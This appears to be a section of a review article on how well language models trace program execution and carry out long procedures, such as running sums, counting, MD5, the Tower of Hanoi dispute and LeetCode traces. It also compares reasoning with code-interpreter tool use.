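Calculation errors include miscounting, such as counting 96 items in a list of 100, and converting numbers to binary incorrectly. About half of all errors began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update, and far fewer began at a branch. So working out which line comes next was usually less of a problem for these models than getting the values right.

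Abdollahi and colleagues then tested whether models would reach the right answer if given the correct result of a calculation they had got wrong. For 439 calculation errors, they wrote the failed calculation in Python themselves and ran it. They gave the model its own reasoning up to the error, together with the correct result, and asked it to continue. The number of wrong answers fell to 181. Some models did not use the result properly, and others made a new mistake later.

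A person had already found the error and written the correct calculation, so this experiment does not show that a model with a tool would have avoided the error. The researchers also do not report how many answers a second attempt alone would have corrected.

The programs the models got wrong also had lower cyclomatic complexity on average (2.8) than those they got right (4.1). Cyclomatic complexity measures only the branching in the source code, and a short function with a single loop can still produce huge numbers or run for thousands of steps. This finding therefore need not conflict with the results on real-world code, where more complex programs were much harder.

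### Right outputs and wrong intermediate values

Models can also predict a program's output correctly but fail when asked about a value partway through the run. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 programming problems. It used 255 programs, about four for each problem that do the same thing in different ways, and 243 questions about values during a run.

In one example, a function goes through the list 1, 5, 9. It doubles each item after the first, adds the item before it and keeps only the last digit of the sum. The task is to predict the second item's new value, which is 1 because 5 × 2 + 1 is 11.

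When the prompt asked for a direct answer, GPT-5 correctly predicted the output of every version of the program on every test input for 84.6% of the problems. It correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution", which means reaching the right output without correctly following the program. When the prompt asked for the steps first, GPT-5's score on intermediate values rose to 64.9%.

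This is weaker evidence of guesswork than it may seem, because the benchmark asks for the output and the intermediate values separately. A model that gets an intermediate value wrong may still have reached the output by a legitimate shortcut, like the formula k × (k + 1) for the loop above.

The low score may also be partly due to how GPT-5 responds to the direct prompt. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 68.0% of the questions about intermediate values and Claude 4.5 correctly answered 62.4%, although both were worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs. With written steps, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68%, despite large differences in how well they predicted outputs. Some of the remaining questions may therefore be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, even though experts checked them.

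Differences between versions of the same program also caused errors. GPT-5 predicted 95.4% of individual outputs correctly, so in most of the problems it failed, it got only some of the versions or inputs wrong. Models usually did best on code written by models from their own family. OpenAI's models, for instance, scored 98.2% on programs written by OpenAI models and lower on the rest. A model that followed only the logic of the code would not show this difference.

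### Training on execution traces

Language models learn about programs mostly from source code, which seldom shows what happens when a program runs. Researchers can supply this information by running programs and training a model on the execution traces.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions. Each training text starts with the source code, then alternates between the values of the local variables and the line that runs next, with an ellipsis for any value that has not changed. The model learns to predict the whole sequence. The team also had another model rewrite many of the recorded runs as ordinary prose, hoping to make the knowledge easier to use in other tasks.

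The finished model scored 94.3% at predicting outputs on CRUXEval, but 51.8% on the real-world problems that Liu and colleagues collected. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini scored between 55% and 58% on the same real-world problems.

Chen and colleagues report an experiment that isolates the effect of the traces, using a smaller version of the model with eight billion parameters. Adding Python traces to the training data raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. This much better prediction of short programs did not measurably help the model repair large ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, it scored 18.4% with the traces and 18.6% without them, after further training on example answers.

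Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, report a gain in writing code. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, and used reinforcement learning. Their method turns each trace into questions about which statement runs next and what value or type a variable then has. The reward is

R = 2 × [(1 − α) × output + α × steps]

where "output" is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise, "steps" is the share of questions about the trace that the model answers correctly, and α is 0.5. A model that predicts the output correctly and answers six of ten questions therefore gets 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. It would get 0.6 for the same six answers with a wrong output.

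This, together with some initial training on worked examples, raised the model's CRUXEval output score from 61.0% to 85.6%. Most of the gain did not depend on the questions about steps, since rewarding only correct predictions of outputs and inputs after the same initial training gave 83.5%. The questions helped much more on tests about the run itself. Accuracy at predicting which statement comes next was 73.0% with them and 51.4% without.

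Tang and colleagues then trained each version to write code, with a reward for passing tests. The version that had only this last stage of training averaged 53.9% on a set of code-writing benchmarks. The one that had first learned to predict outputs and inputs averaged 54.9%, and the one that had also learned to predict steps averaged 57.1%. Extra training alone can't easily explain the gap between the last two, because both went through the same number of stages.

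The difference in tasks may explain why ExecVerify improved code writing while Meta's traces did not improve repairs. Most of the code-writing benchmarks ask for a short function or a competition solution, where it helps directly to know what a few lines will do. To fix a fault in a large project, a model first has to find the relevant code, and it can usually run the program instead of predicting the result. The training methods also differ. Meta's Code World Model learned to reproduce traces, while ExecVerify rewarded correct answers about them.

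## Tests of long executions, puzzles and simulated systems

When a model gets a program's output wrong, it may have misread the code, taken the wrong branch or miscalculated a value. To test long execution on its own, researchers use tasks with very easy steps and give the model the rules, and sometimes the order of the steps. Any error must then come from carrying out a step incorrectly or losing track of the state between steps.

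### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the tester names one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If "apple" stands for 34, "river" for −12 and "chair" for 57, the correct replies to these words, in order, are 34, 22 and 79. The table supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the model has nothing to plan because the tester chooses the words.

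The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the test had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without an error in fewer than half of its runs. If accuracy were the same at every turn, a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error would correspond to an accuracy of about 95% per turn. First-turn accuracy was higher than that, and the turn-by-turn scores confirmed that accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

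The models stayed close to perfect over many turns when each step only required looking up numbers or only required adding two given numbers. When the tester supplied the numbers and the models kept the running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when the models also had to look up the numbers.

As such a conversation gets longer, it also contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of those mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked whether each reply correctly updated the previous total, so a model that saw a wrong total of 80 and added 5 to get 85 was marked correct.

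With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Planted errors may have this effect because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a transcript full of wrong totals probably continues with another wrong total.

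Self-conditioning violates the compounding formula's assumption that steps are independent. But it cannot cause the first error in a run, because the history contains no errors until then, so it does not shorten a horizon that counts only error-free runs. It matters more for tasks in which a model could still recover from an error.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which reason at length before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may explain the result. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to simply continue the text. Prompting other models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the older turns no longer matter. Asking models to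 recheck the total in each turn had mixed results, because it used up the available context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

Sinha and colleagues then gave each model the whole list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reached no more than six words. These figures date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four leaders. The 80% threshold is stricter than the usual 50%. If every step had the same chance of error, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps and a 50% horizon of about 6,800 steps.

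Adding up a list is a problem in TC0, so a future network might learn to do it in one pass. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably need sequential steps. Without written steps, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices. Written reasoning again improved results greatly.

### Counting identical items

Counting is simpler still, and models can do it for a long time if they write down each new value. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models kept an explicit counter correctly at the same sizes at which they lost track of the running sum. Each turn added only 1 to the counter, whereas the running sum needed a lookup and a two-digit addition.

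Models do much worse when the items arrive all at once and look the same. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the items in strings such as "a,a,a,a". They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Between the oldest and newest models tested, the median rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a typical model could read grew about eightyfold.

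As length increases, accuracy typically drops abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. Accuracy also depends on the symbols used. One leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with section signs. A procedure that added 1 for each item would not depend on the punctuation.

Reasoning did not help the typical model either. For 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan contrast this with a task in which models track four objects through a series of swaps, where reasoning improved 12 of 13 models and the median capacity rose by a factor of 4.6.

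Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can find the place it refers to. A model can write "after the third swap, the ball is in the box" and find the third swap again, because each swap has its own wording. A note such as "37 so far" does not help if the model can't tell which of several hundred identical letters was the 37th. In the turn-by-turn counter, the model can find its place by the turns. Copying the items out again would not remove the limit, because the two models that Dai and Fan tested could copy the string exactly only up to a few hundred items.

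Past their limit, some models make errors of exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and the last digit stayed correct throughout the tested range. The same error remained common when the model had to answer in English words (31 of 62 errors) or with spaces between the digits (42 of 58). This makes a slip in writing the digits of the final answer a less likely cause, but the model reasons before it answers and could have lost the hundred there. These errors resemble GPT-J's sums that were off by exactly 10, but Dai and Fan could not inspect Gemini's internals to see whether the cause is similar.

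In six open-weight models, a simple probe of the early layers still gave values that rose with the true count beyond the limit, though less steeply than below it. In the last layer, the values fell as the true count rose. The early layers therefore retain some information about the count that does not reach the answer.

It is not clear how much this limit matters outside the test. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the length of software tasks a model could complete, even after Dai and Fan adjusted for general ability. They do not claim that counting is necessary for such work, and a model working on software usually writes down its progress.

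### MD5 in 196 tool calls

A running sum tests arithmetic and state at the same time. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, left the arithmetic to exact tools, so that the model only had to carry the state. They used gpt-oss-120b to compute MD5, an old algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit code called a digest. The algorithm starts with four fixed 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and changes them in 64 rounds. Each round calculates

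new b = b + rotate(a + f + K + M)

where f combines the bits of b, c and d, K is a constant for the round, and M is a piece of the text. "Rotate" shifts the bits to the left and puts those that fall off the end back on the right. All sums keep only the last 32 bits. The other numbers then change places: the old d becomes a, the old b becomes c, and the old c becomes d.

In each of the 64 rounds, the model called one tool for the constants, one for f and one for the new b. Two more calls before the first round and two after the last brought the total to 196. Between calls, the model had to copy ten-digit numbers into the right places and reassign the variables itself. For example, 4023233417 is b and 2562383102 is c in the first round, and they become c and d in the second. Pai and Xian avoided texts with well-known digests so that the model could not recall the answer.

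The researchers logged 105 sessions on one provider's servers. The model produced a digest in 34 of them, and 21 of the digests were correct, which is 62% of the finished runs and 20% of all sessions. The actual success rate is hard to determine because the 71 sessions without a digest include both failures, in which the model looped or stopped early, and development runs that the researchers aborted. By the compounding formula, success rates of 20% and 62% correspond to about 99.2% and 99.8% accuracy per call. On a second provider's servers, the same model produced no correct digest in 73 sessions.

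The tools were exact, but the model sometimes gave them the wrong numbers. If it passes an old value of b instead of the current one, the tool returns a correct result for the wrong input, and every later round builds on that result. The most common slip was in reassigning the variables a, b, c and d at the end of a round. Pai and Xian checked that one slip was enough to produce a wrong digest by putting the first wrong value into a correct implementation of MD5 and calculating the digest.

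Sometimes the model lost its place instead. In seven long runs, it skipped from round 39 to round 48. The rounds come in four blocks of 16 that calculate f differently, and the model left out the second half of the third block. Those eight rounds contain 24 calls, so a run with only this error ends after 172 calls instead of 196. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* contrasts the round number, which was only implicit in the run, with the written counter, which did not slip.

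Success depended most on whether the model could read its own earlier reasoning. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a channel separate from its visible replies, and providers differ in whether they include that text in the next turn's input. Without it, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. It could still see the numbers in the earlier tool calls and returns, but had lost any notes on which number was now a, b, c or d and what came next.

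Missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because copying the same reasoning word for word into the visible reply did not help. Training may have taught the model to use its reasoning only when it appeared in the usual channel. Qwen3's thinking models did not need their earlier reasoning for the running sum, but there they only had to track a single number.

Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with further calls to gpt-oss-120b, taking a majority vote on each calculation. Most failed runs still went wrong because the model carrying the state failed to keep four numbers in order, and correcting every wrong calculation did not rescue those runs.

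### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument in June 2025 about whether reasoning models can follow a procedure at all. Shojaee and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini for complete lists of moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and eight need 255. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon fell to almost zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

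The collapse looks especially sudden because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If accuracy per move is constant, this roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves half of all seven-disc puzzles would solve about a quarter with eight discs, 6% with nine and 0.4% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% with eight discs. Squaring that gives about 3% with nine, and the model did fail at nine. A steep drop alone is therefore not evidence that a model suddenly loses the ability to reason.

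#### Was the answer too long?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributes the failures to the length of the answers. When someone else repeated the test, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for solutions with up to 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before this point, and argues that the models cut their answers short even when they had room to continue.

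In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes much earlier than this explanation would predict. With eight discs it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. If a model only stopped early, the moves it had listed would still be correct, so neither a real token limit nor a habit of abbreviating explains a wrong move at that stage.

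The early errors also suggest that accuracy per move varies. If a model had a constant error rate and solved half of all seven-disc puzzles, its first error in failed eight-disc runs would come around move 100 on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. Something about the larger puzzle seems to make each move less reliable, beyond any effect of the number of moves so far.

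Critics also blamed random sampling, which could occasionally pick a wrong token in a long list. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding. It failed at eight discs instead of nine, so sampling was not the main cause. Small errors could still have added up, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then put the resulting position into a new prompt and asked again. Each answer was short, but in ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the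 solution.

#### Did the models know the method?

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable percentage. The models could therefore state a correct general method, but they may not have worked it out themselves, because the program is a standard textbook example and is the same for 15 discs as for three. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs because they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps.

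They had also put the method into the prompt as pseudocode, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. This fits Lawsen's result, since supplying a method changes little if the model already knows it. Together, the results suggest that the models failed at carrying out the method, at least when they had to write the whole list.

This pseudocode moves eight discs by moving seven out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the seven back on top. It moves the seven in the same way, and so on down to one disc. Following it without tools is difficult because the model has to keep track of up to eight unfinished instructions as well as the discs.

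Shojaee and colleagues also found no improvement in a second puzzle, which involves swapping red and blue checkers along a line. That result is weaker evidence about execution because the pseudocode tries possible moves and goes back when they fail, so the model still has to search for the solution.

#### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's most clear-cut objection concerned a different puzzle in the same paper, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original test counted every failure on these cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that models mostly failed with only three pairs, which need 11 crossings.

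Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable versions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that it easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, and those with a boat for four even with 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, nearly all repeating the same pattern. The model could therefore manage a long answer when the next step was obvious and the state was simple.

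#### One move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used a program to keep track of the discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 chose one move at a time through a tool call. The program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the models could also see all their earlier moves. Their performance collapsed with fewer discs than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. They often returned to positions they had already visited and then repeated the same unhelpful moves.

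Each result comes from a single run, and the interactive test used the standard versions of both models, not the reasoning versions. The test is therefore weak evidence about exactly where the collapse begins. The table shows how each version of the test divides the work.

| Version of the test | Who chooses the moves | Who keeps the positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | Model | Model | Collapse from seven or eight discs |
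| Complete list, method supplied | Model, following the method | Model | About the same |
| Program for 15 discs | Program the model writes | Program | Mostly correct, few trials |
| A few moves per prompt | Model | Restated in each prompt | Failure from about eight discs |
| One move per call | Model | Puzzle program | Earlier collapse, with loops |

The last two versions should have been much easier if the models' only problem was losing track of the discs, so the models evidently also had trouble choosing a good move from a given position. They may not have needed to do this when writing a complete list, because the standard solution always starts the same way and a model can continue a familiar sequence. Su and colleagues suggest that memorised solutions may have helped the models in the complete-list version. A model that starts from a position in the middle has to work out which part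 of the solution it has reached.

The dispute therefore has no single answer. The models could write the general method as a program, which is evidence of a kind of planning knowledge, but they could not reliably apply it, either over a long list or to one position at a time. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the limit of seven or eight discs may not apply to current models.

### Programs that run for thousands of lines

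In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of procedures. They collected problems and solution programs from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and asked models to solve each problem for a particular input. They measured difficulty by the number of lines the solution program executes on that input, so a three-line loop that runs ten times counts as 30 lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each of three difficulty levels.

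| Median lines executed | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 25.0 |
| 30,683 | 48.3 | 36.6 | 29.1 | 7.3 |
| 183,628 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 4.3 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model without a reasoning mode, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with more reasoning effort, reaching 33.6% at the hardest level.

GPT-5's scores are too high for a model that executes every line. If accuracy per line were constant, a score of 84% at the first level would imply about 1% at the second and almost zero at the third. Ding and colleagues also estimate that each line takes at least ten tokens, so the third level would require more than a million tokens of reasoning, far more than these models can write. Most correct answers at that level must therefore come from guesses or shortcuts, such as a better algorithm or a pattern in the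 input.

The researchers tried to limit this by removing any problem for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered all five trial inputs correctly at the hardest level. This filter lowered the scores, especially for those two models. For comparison, seven computer science students correctly answered 75% of 20 questions from the easiest level, though they could look up solutions and use tools as long as they did not run a program for the whole problem.

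To find out what goes wrong, Ding and colleagues studied QwQ, an older open reasoning model, on two simple tasks. In the first, it had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It failed completely once the list had 1,000 numbers. Its arithmetic was right, but it overlooked numbers it had already processed or gave the wrong positions for the right pair. In the second task, it had to find a word in a grid of letters by moving from square to square. When the word was about 20 letters long, it usually failed because it kept rechecking the same paths instead of trying new ones.

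In both cases, the model fails to keep track of state, namely which numbers have appeared and which paths it has tried. A longer context did not solve the problem, at least for Qwen3-8B. When Ding and colleagues extended its context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, its scores changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points at any level.

### Cellular automata and game worlds

The task becomes easier when outside code stores the state and the model only has to apply a local rule. Utimula (2026) tested this in *LOGOS-CA* with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell was empty, a tree, burning or ash. A tree catches fire if any of its eight neighbours is burning, a burning cell turns to ash, and the other cells stay the same. The grid was 11 × 11, with a fire in the centre.

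At each step, a program made one call to the model per cell, which gave the descriptions of the cell and its neighbours and asked for the cell's next description. One step took 121 calls, and eight steps took 968. The program assembled the new grid from the answers, so the model did not have to carry information from one call to the next.

GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o reproduced the correct simulation without error. GPT-5 mini was mostly right but sometimes gave an answer in an invalid format. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano went wrong at the first step. Utimula did not adjust the prompts for them and used a sampling setting that adds randomness, so they might do better under other conditions.

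The small models' failures show how an error can persist even with outside storage. Each cell's description contained both the rule and the state, and the model had to copy the rule into every new description. In one corner cell, GPT-4o mini changed a tree to ash, although a tree has to burn first. Later it left out the rule, and then the format too. The program stored each of these descriptions and sent it back as the starting point for the next step.

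GPT-4o got its perfect result while processing only nine cells at a time, and many of the decisions were trivial because nothing near the cell was burning. Simulating the whole grid in one reply would also require it to keep 121 states in order and use only old values until the step was complete. The result therefore doesn't show that it could simulate a forest fire alone.

In text-based games, a model must also decide what to do. In ALFWorld, a model carries out household tasks by typing commands, and the game keeps track of the rooms and objects. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed runs and estimated that about 48% of the ALFWorld failures resembled self-conditioning. In one, the model's first summary left out which objects it had visited and what it had done there, and its later summaries left out the same details. The researchers caution that whether a step is correct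 is often a matter of judgement, so these estimates are less exact than the results for the running sum.

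## Comparisons of the same task with and without a code interpreter

In the running sum and the Tower of Hanoi, models often had the right procedure but made mistakes carrying it out. A code interpreter carries out the procedure for the model, so comparing the same model's scores with and without one shows roughly how many of its errors came from execution.

### What happens in a tool call

In the number game Countdown, a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model to play it with a calculator. In one game the numbers were 99, 11, 46 and 48, and the target was 44. The model worked out in writing that 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44. It then wrote the expression (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) between two markers that request a calculation. Ordinary code paused the model, evaluated the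 expression and inserted the result, 44, into the text. The model then resumed and gave the expression as its answer.

A call to a code interpreter works the same way, with a program in place of the expression.

| Step | Carried out by | Exact or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to make a call | Model | Predicted |
| Writing the program | Model | Predicted |
| Recognising the request and pausing the model | Ordinary code | Exact, if the request has the expected format |
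| Running the program | Interpreter | Exact, for the program as written |
| Adding the tool return to the context | Ordinary code | Exact |
| Reading the tool return and writing the answer | Model | Predicted |

Calculations run in a code interpreter can still contain rounding errors. Python handles whole numbers of any length exactly but rounds most decimal fractions, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004.

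If a model using a code interpreter gets each of its three steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the call succeeds about 97% of the time. This rate is the same for one addition as for a loop with a million iterations, provided the two programs are equally easy to write, whereas without a tool the chance of success falls with each step of the computation.

### Programs in place of written reasoning

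The two groups that moved calculation out of the network in 2022 prompted models with worked examples whose solutions were short programs. In one example from Gao, Madaan and colleagues, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by the price and subtracts the result from Olivia's money. The example leaves out the answer, $8, because the interpreter will calculate it.

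Word problems of this kind require little arithmetic. About half the numbers in GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao, Madaan and colleagues therefore built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. If Olivia starts with $4,586,113, the reasoning stays the same but the answer becomes $4,586,098. The table gives the percentage of problems that OpenAI's Codex model solved.

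| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Written reasoning | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Program run in Python | 72.0 | 61.2 |

Large numbers might have confused the model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic. To check, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning on the two versions of each question. It was nearly identical in 16 of 25 cases, which suggests that arithmetic was the main problem.

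Accuracy with programs also fell 11 points on GSM-Hard, although Python adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. Some of the altered questions may no longer make sense. For example, a person who eats three eggs for breakfast in the original might eat three million in the new version, which could affect the model's answer.

The other group, Chen, Ma and colleagues, scored 61.8% on GSM-Hard with a similar method. They also tried keeping the written reasoning and correcting its calculations with a calculator. On GSM8K, this raised Codex's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the calculator made no difference, while programs raised accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1%. The researchers attribute the calculator's weak results to how rigidly it corrected a finished text. Programs can also repeat a step fifty times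 or pass an equation to a solver, which a corrected text cannot do, and they helped most on questions that needed these operations.

Accuracy also depended on how the model wrote the program, even though the interpreter was equally exact every time. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2% when the variables had names like a and b, and to 45.8% when the model had to put the whole calculation into one equation.

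### Running a program or tracing it

A model that switches from written reasoning to an interpreter writes code instead of prose, and the interpreter, not the model, executes it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes by adding an intermediate version, in which the model writes a program and then traces it in its own reasoning. They tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks.

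The models solved 17.2% of the problems with ordinary written reasoning and 17.4% when they wrote a program and traced it themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Python ran the same programs, the score rose to 48.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from executing the code.

The gain from running a program instead of tracing it has two parts:

gain = P(program right, trace wrong) − P(program wrong, trace right)

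The models traced a correct program to a wrong answer in 33.1% of all cases, and traced a failed program to the right answer in 1.6%. Running the programs in an interpreter was therefore more accurate by about 31.5 points. When the program was correct, tracing it gave a wrong answer about two times in three. When the program failed, tracing it gave the right answer only about 3% of the time.

These are low scores by current standards. The six models included GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x22B, and the newest were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codestral-2508. Tong and colleagues report that the results generally held for stronger models on a smaller set of problems. The size of the gap will depend on how long the programs run, since leading models now trace short functions almost perfectly.

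Long addition is even simpler, since the program needs only one line. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding numbers of up to 100 digits, with and without code execution. Code execution was the only setting in their study in which accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers grew. The model usually wrote a short Python script, and the remaining errors occurred when it did not call the tool or miscopied the result. To add two 100-digit numbers, it still had to copy 200 digits into the program and about 100 back out, so copying long numbers must have been far easier for it than adding them.

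### When the program is wrong

An interpreter is less useful when the model often writes faulty programs. This matters for the task in *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which the model reads the description of a programming problem and one input, and has to predict the correct output. The model has no finished program to run, so it must first work out what such a program would do.

The researchers compared two methods. In the first, the model writes a program and Python runs it. In the second, the model writes pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in nearly ordinary language) and traces it by reasoning. DuET, their own approach, makes ten attempts with each method and takes a vote, giving extra weight to a method whose attempts all agree. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for GPT-4 Turbo.

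| Method | Generated program correct | Generated program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | 100 | 39.4 |
| Tracing pseudocode | 86.7 | 53.9 |
| Vote between the two | 97.3 | 51.1 |

A program counts as wrong here if it fails on at least one input, so it may still give the right output on others. On these figures, tracing pseudocode would be better overall only if more than about 48% of the programs were wrong.

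The length of the run also mattered. Up to about 100 executed lines, tracing pseudocode often worked better than running the program. This may be because a short program can contain a small slip that the pseudocode avoids, such as a loop that stops one item too early. Beyond that length, running the program was more reliable, which may be because the model has many chances to make a mistake while tracing a long run.

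Other results in the study weaken the case for pseudocode. On a larger set of 442 problems, tracing pseudocode was no better than asking for the output several times and taking a vote (74.1% against 74.2%). Running programs reached 75.5%, and the combination reached about 81%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining two methods that make different mistakes. This may also explain why tracing corrected so few answers in the study by Tong and colleagues, where the models traced the same faulty program that Python had run.

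These tests used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models are better at both writing programs and tracing them, so the crossover at 100 lines may have moved in either direction.

### What a calculator cannot correct

An exact tool can still leave the hardest part of a problem to the model. In Countdown, Xu and Wang distinguished calculation errors, which are wrong results anywhere in the reasoning, from planning errors, in which the final expression misses the target. Without a calculator, their model often miscalculated with both three and four numbers. Planning errors became much more common with four numbers.

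They then tested trained versions of the model on 1,024 new problems. The table gives the percentage solved at the first attempt.

| Training | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 56.6 |

The best version with a calculator, which was trained with a different reinforcement learning method, solved 66.0% of the problems. It failed on the rest even though it could check any calculation.

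Part of the gain in the first row may come from better training examples rather than from the calculator. To produce examples with tool calls, Xu and Wang corrected the mistakes in their original examples, and where the model could not finish a corrected solution, they inserted the answer from an exact solver.

The game of making 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48 illustrates the limit of a calculator's help. A version of the model without a calculator failed all 16 attempts. In one, it kept subtracting 46 or 48 from 99 and finally submitted an expression equal to 86, which it had already rejected as too far from 44. The version with a calculator succeeded in four of 16 attempts, but in the published example it found the solution before calling the calculator and used the call only to confirm it.

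A program run in a code interpreter could also have found the plan by searching. Four numbers have 24 possible orders, with 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A computer can try them all in a moment, but only if the model writes the search program.

To answer questions about financial reports with an interpreter, a model still has to choose the right values and write the correct logic. Chen, Ma and colleagues reviewed 198 answers marked wrong that Codex had reached by writing programs. In 47% of them, the program used wrong values from the report, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. The remaining 5% were correct. An interpreter cannot detect that a program uses last year's revenue instead of this year's.

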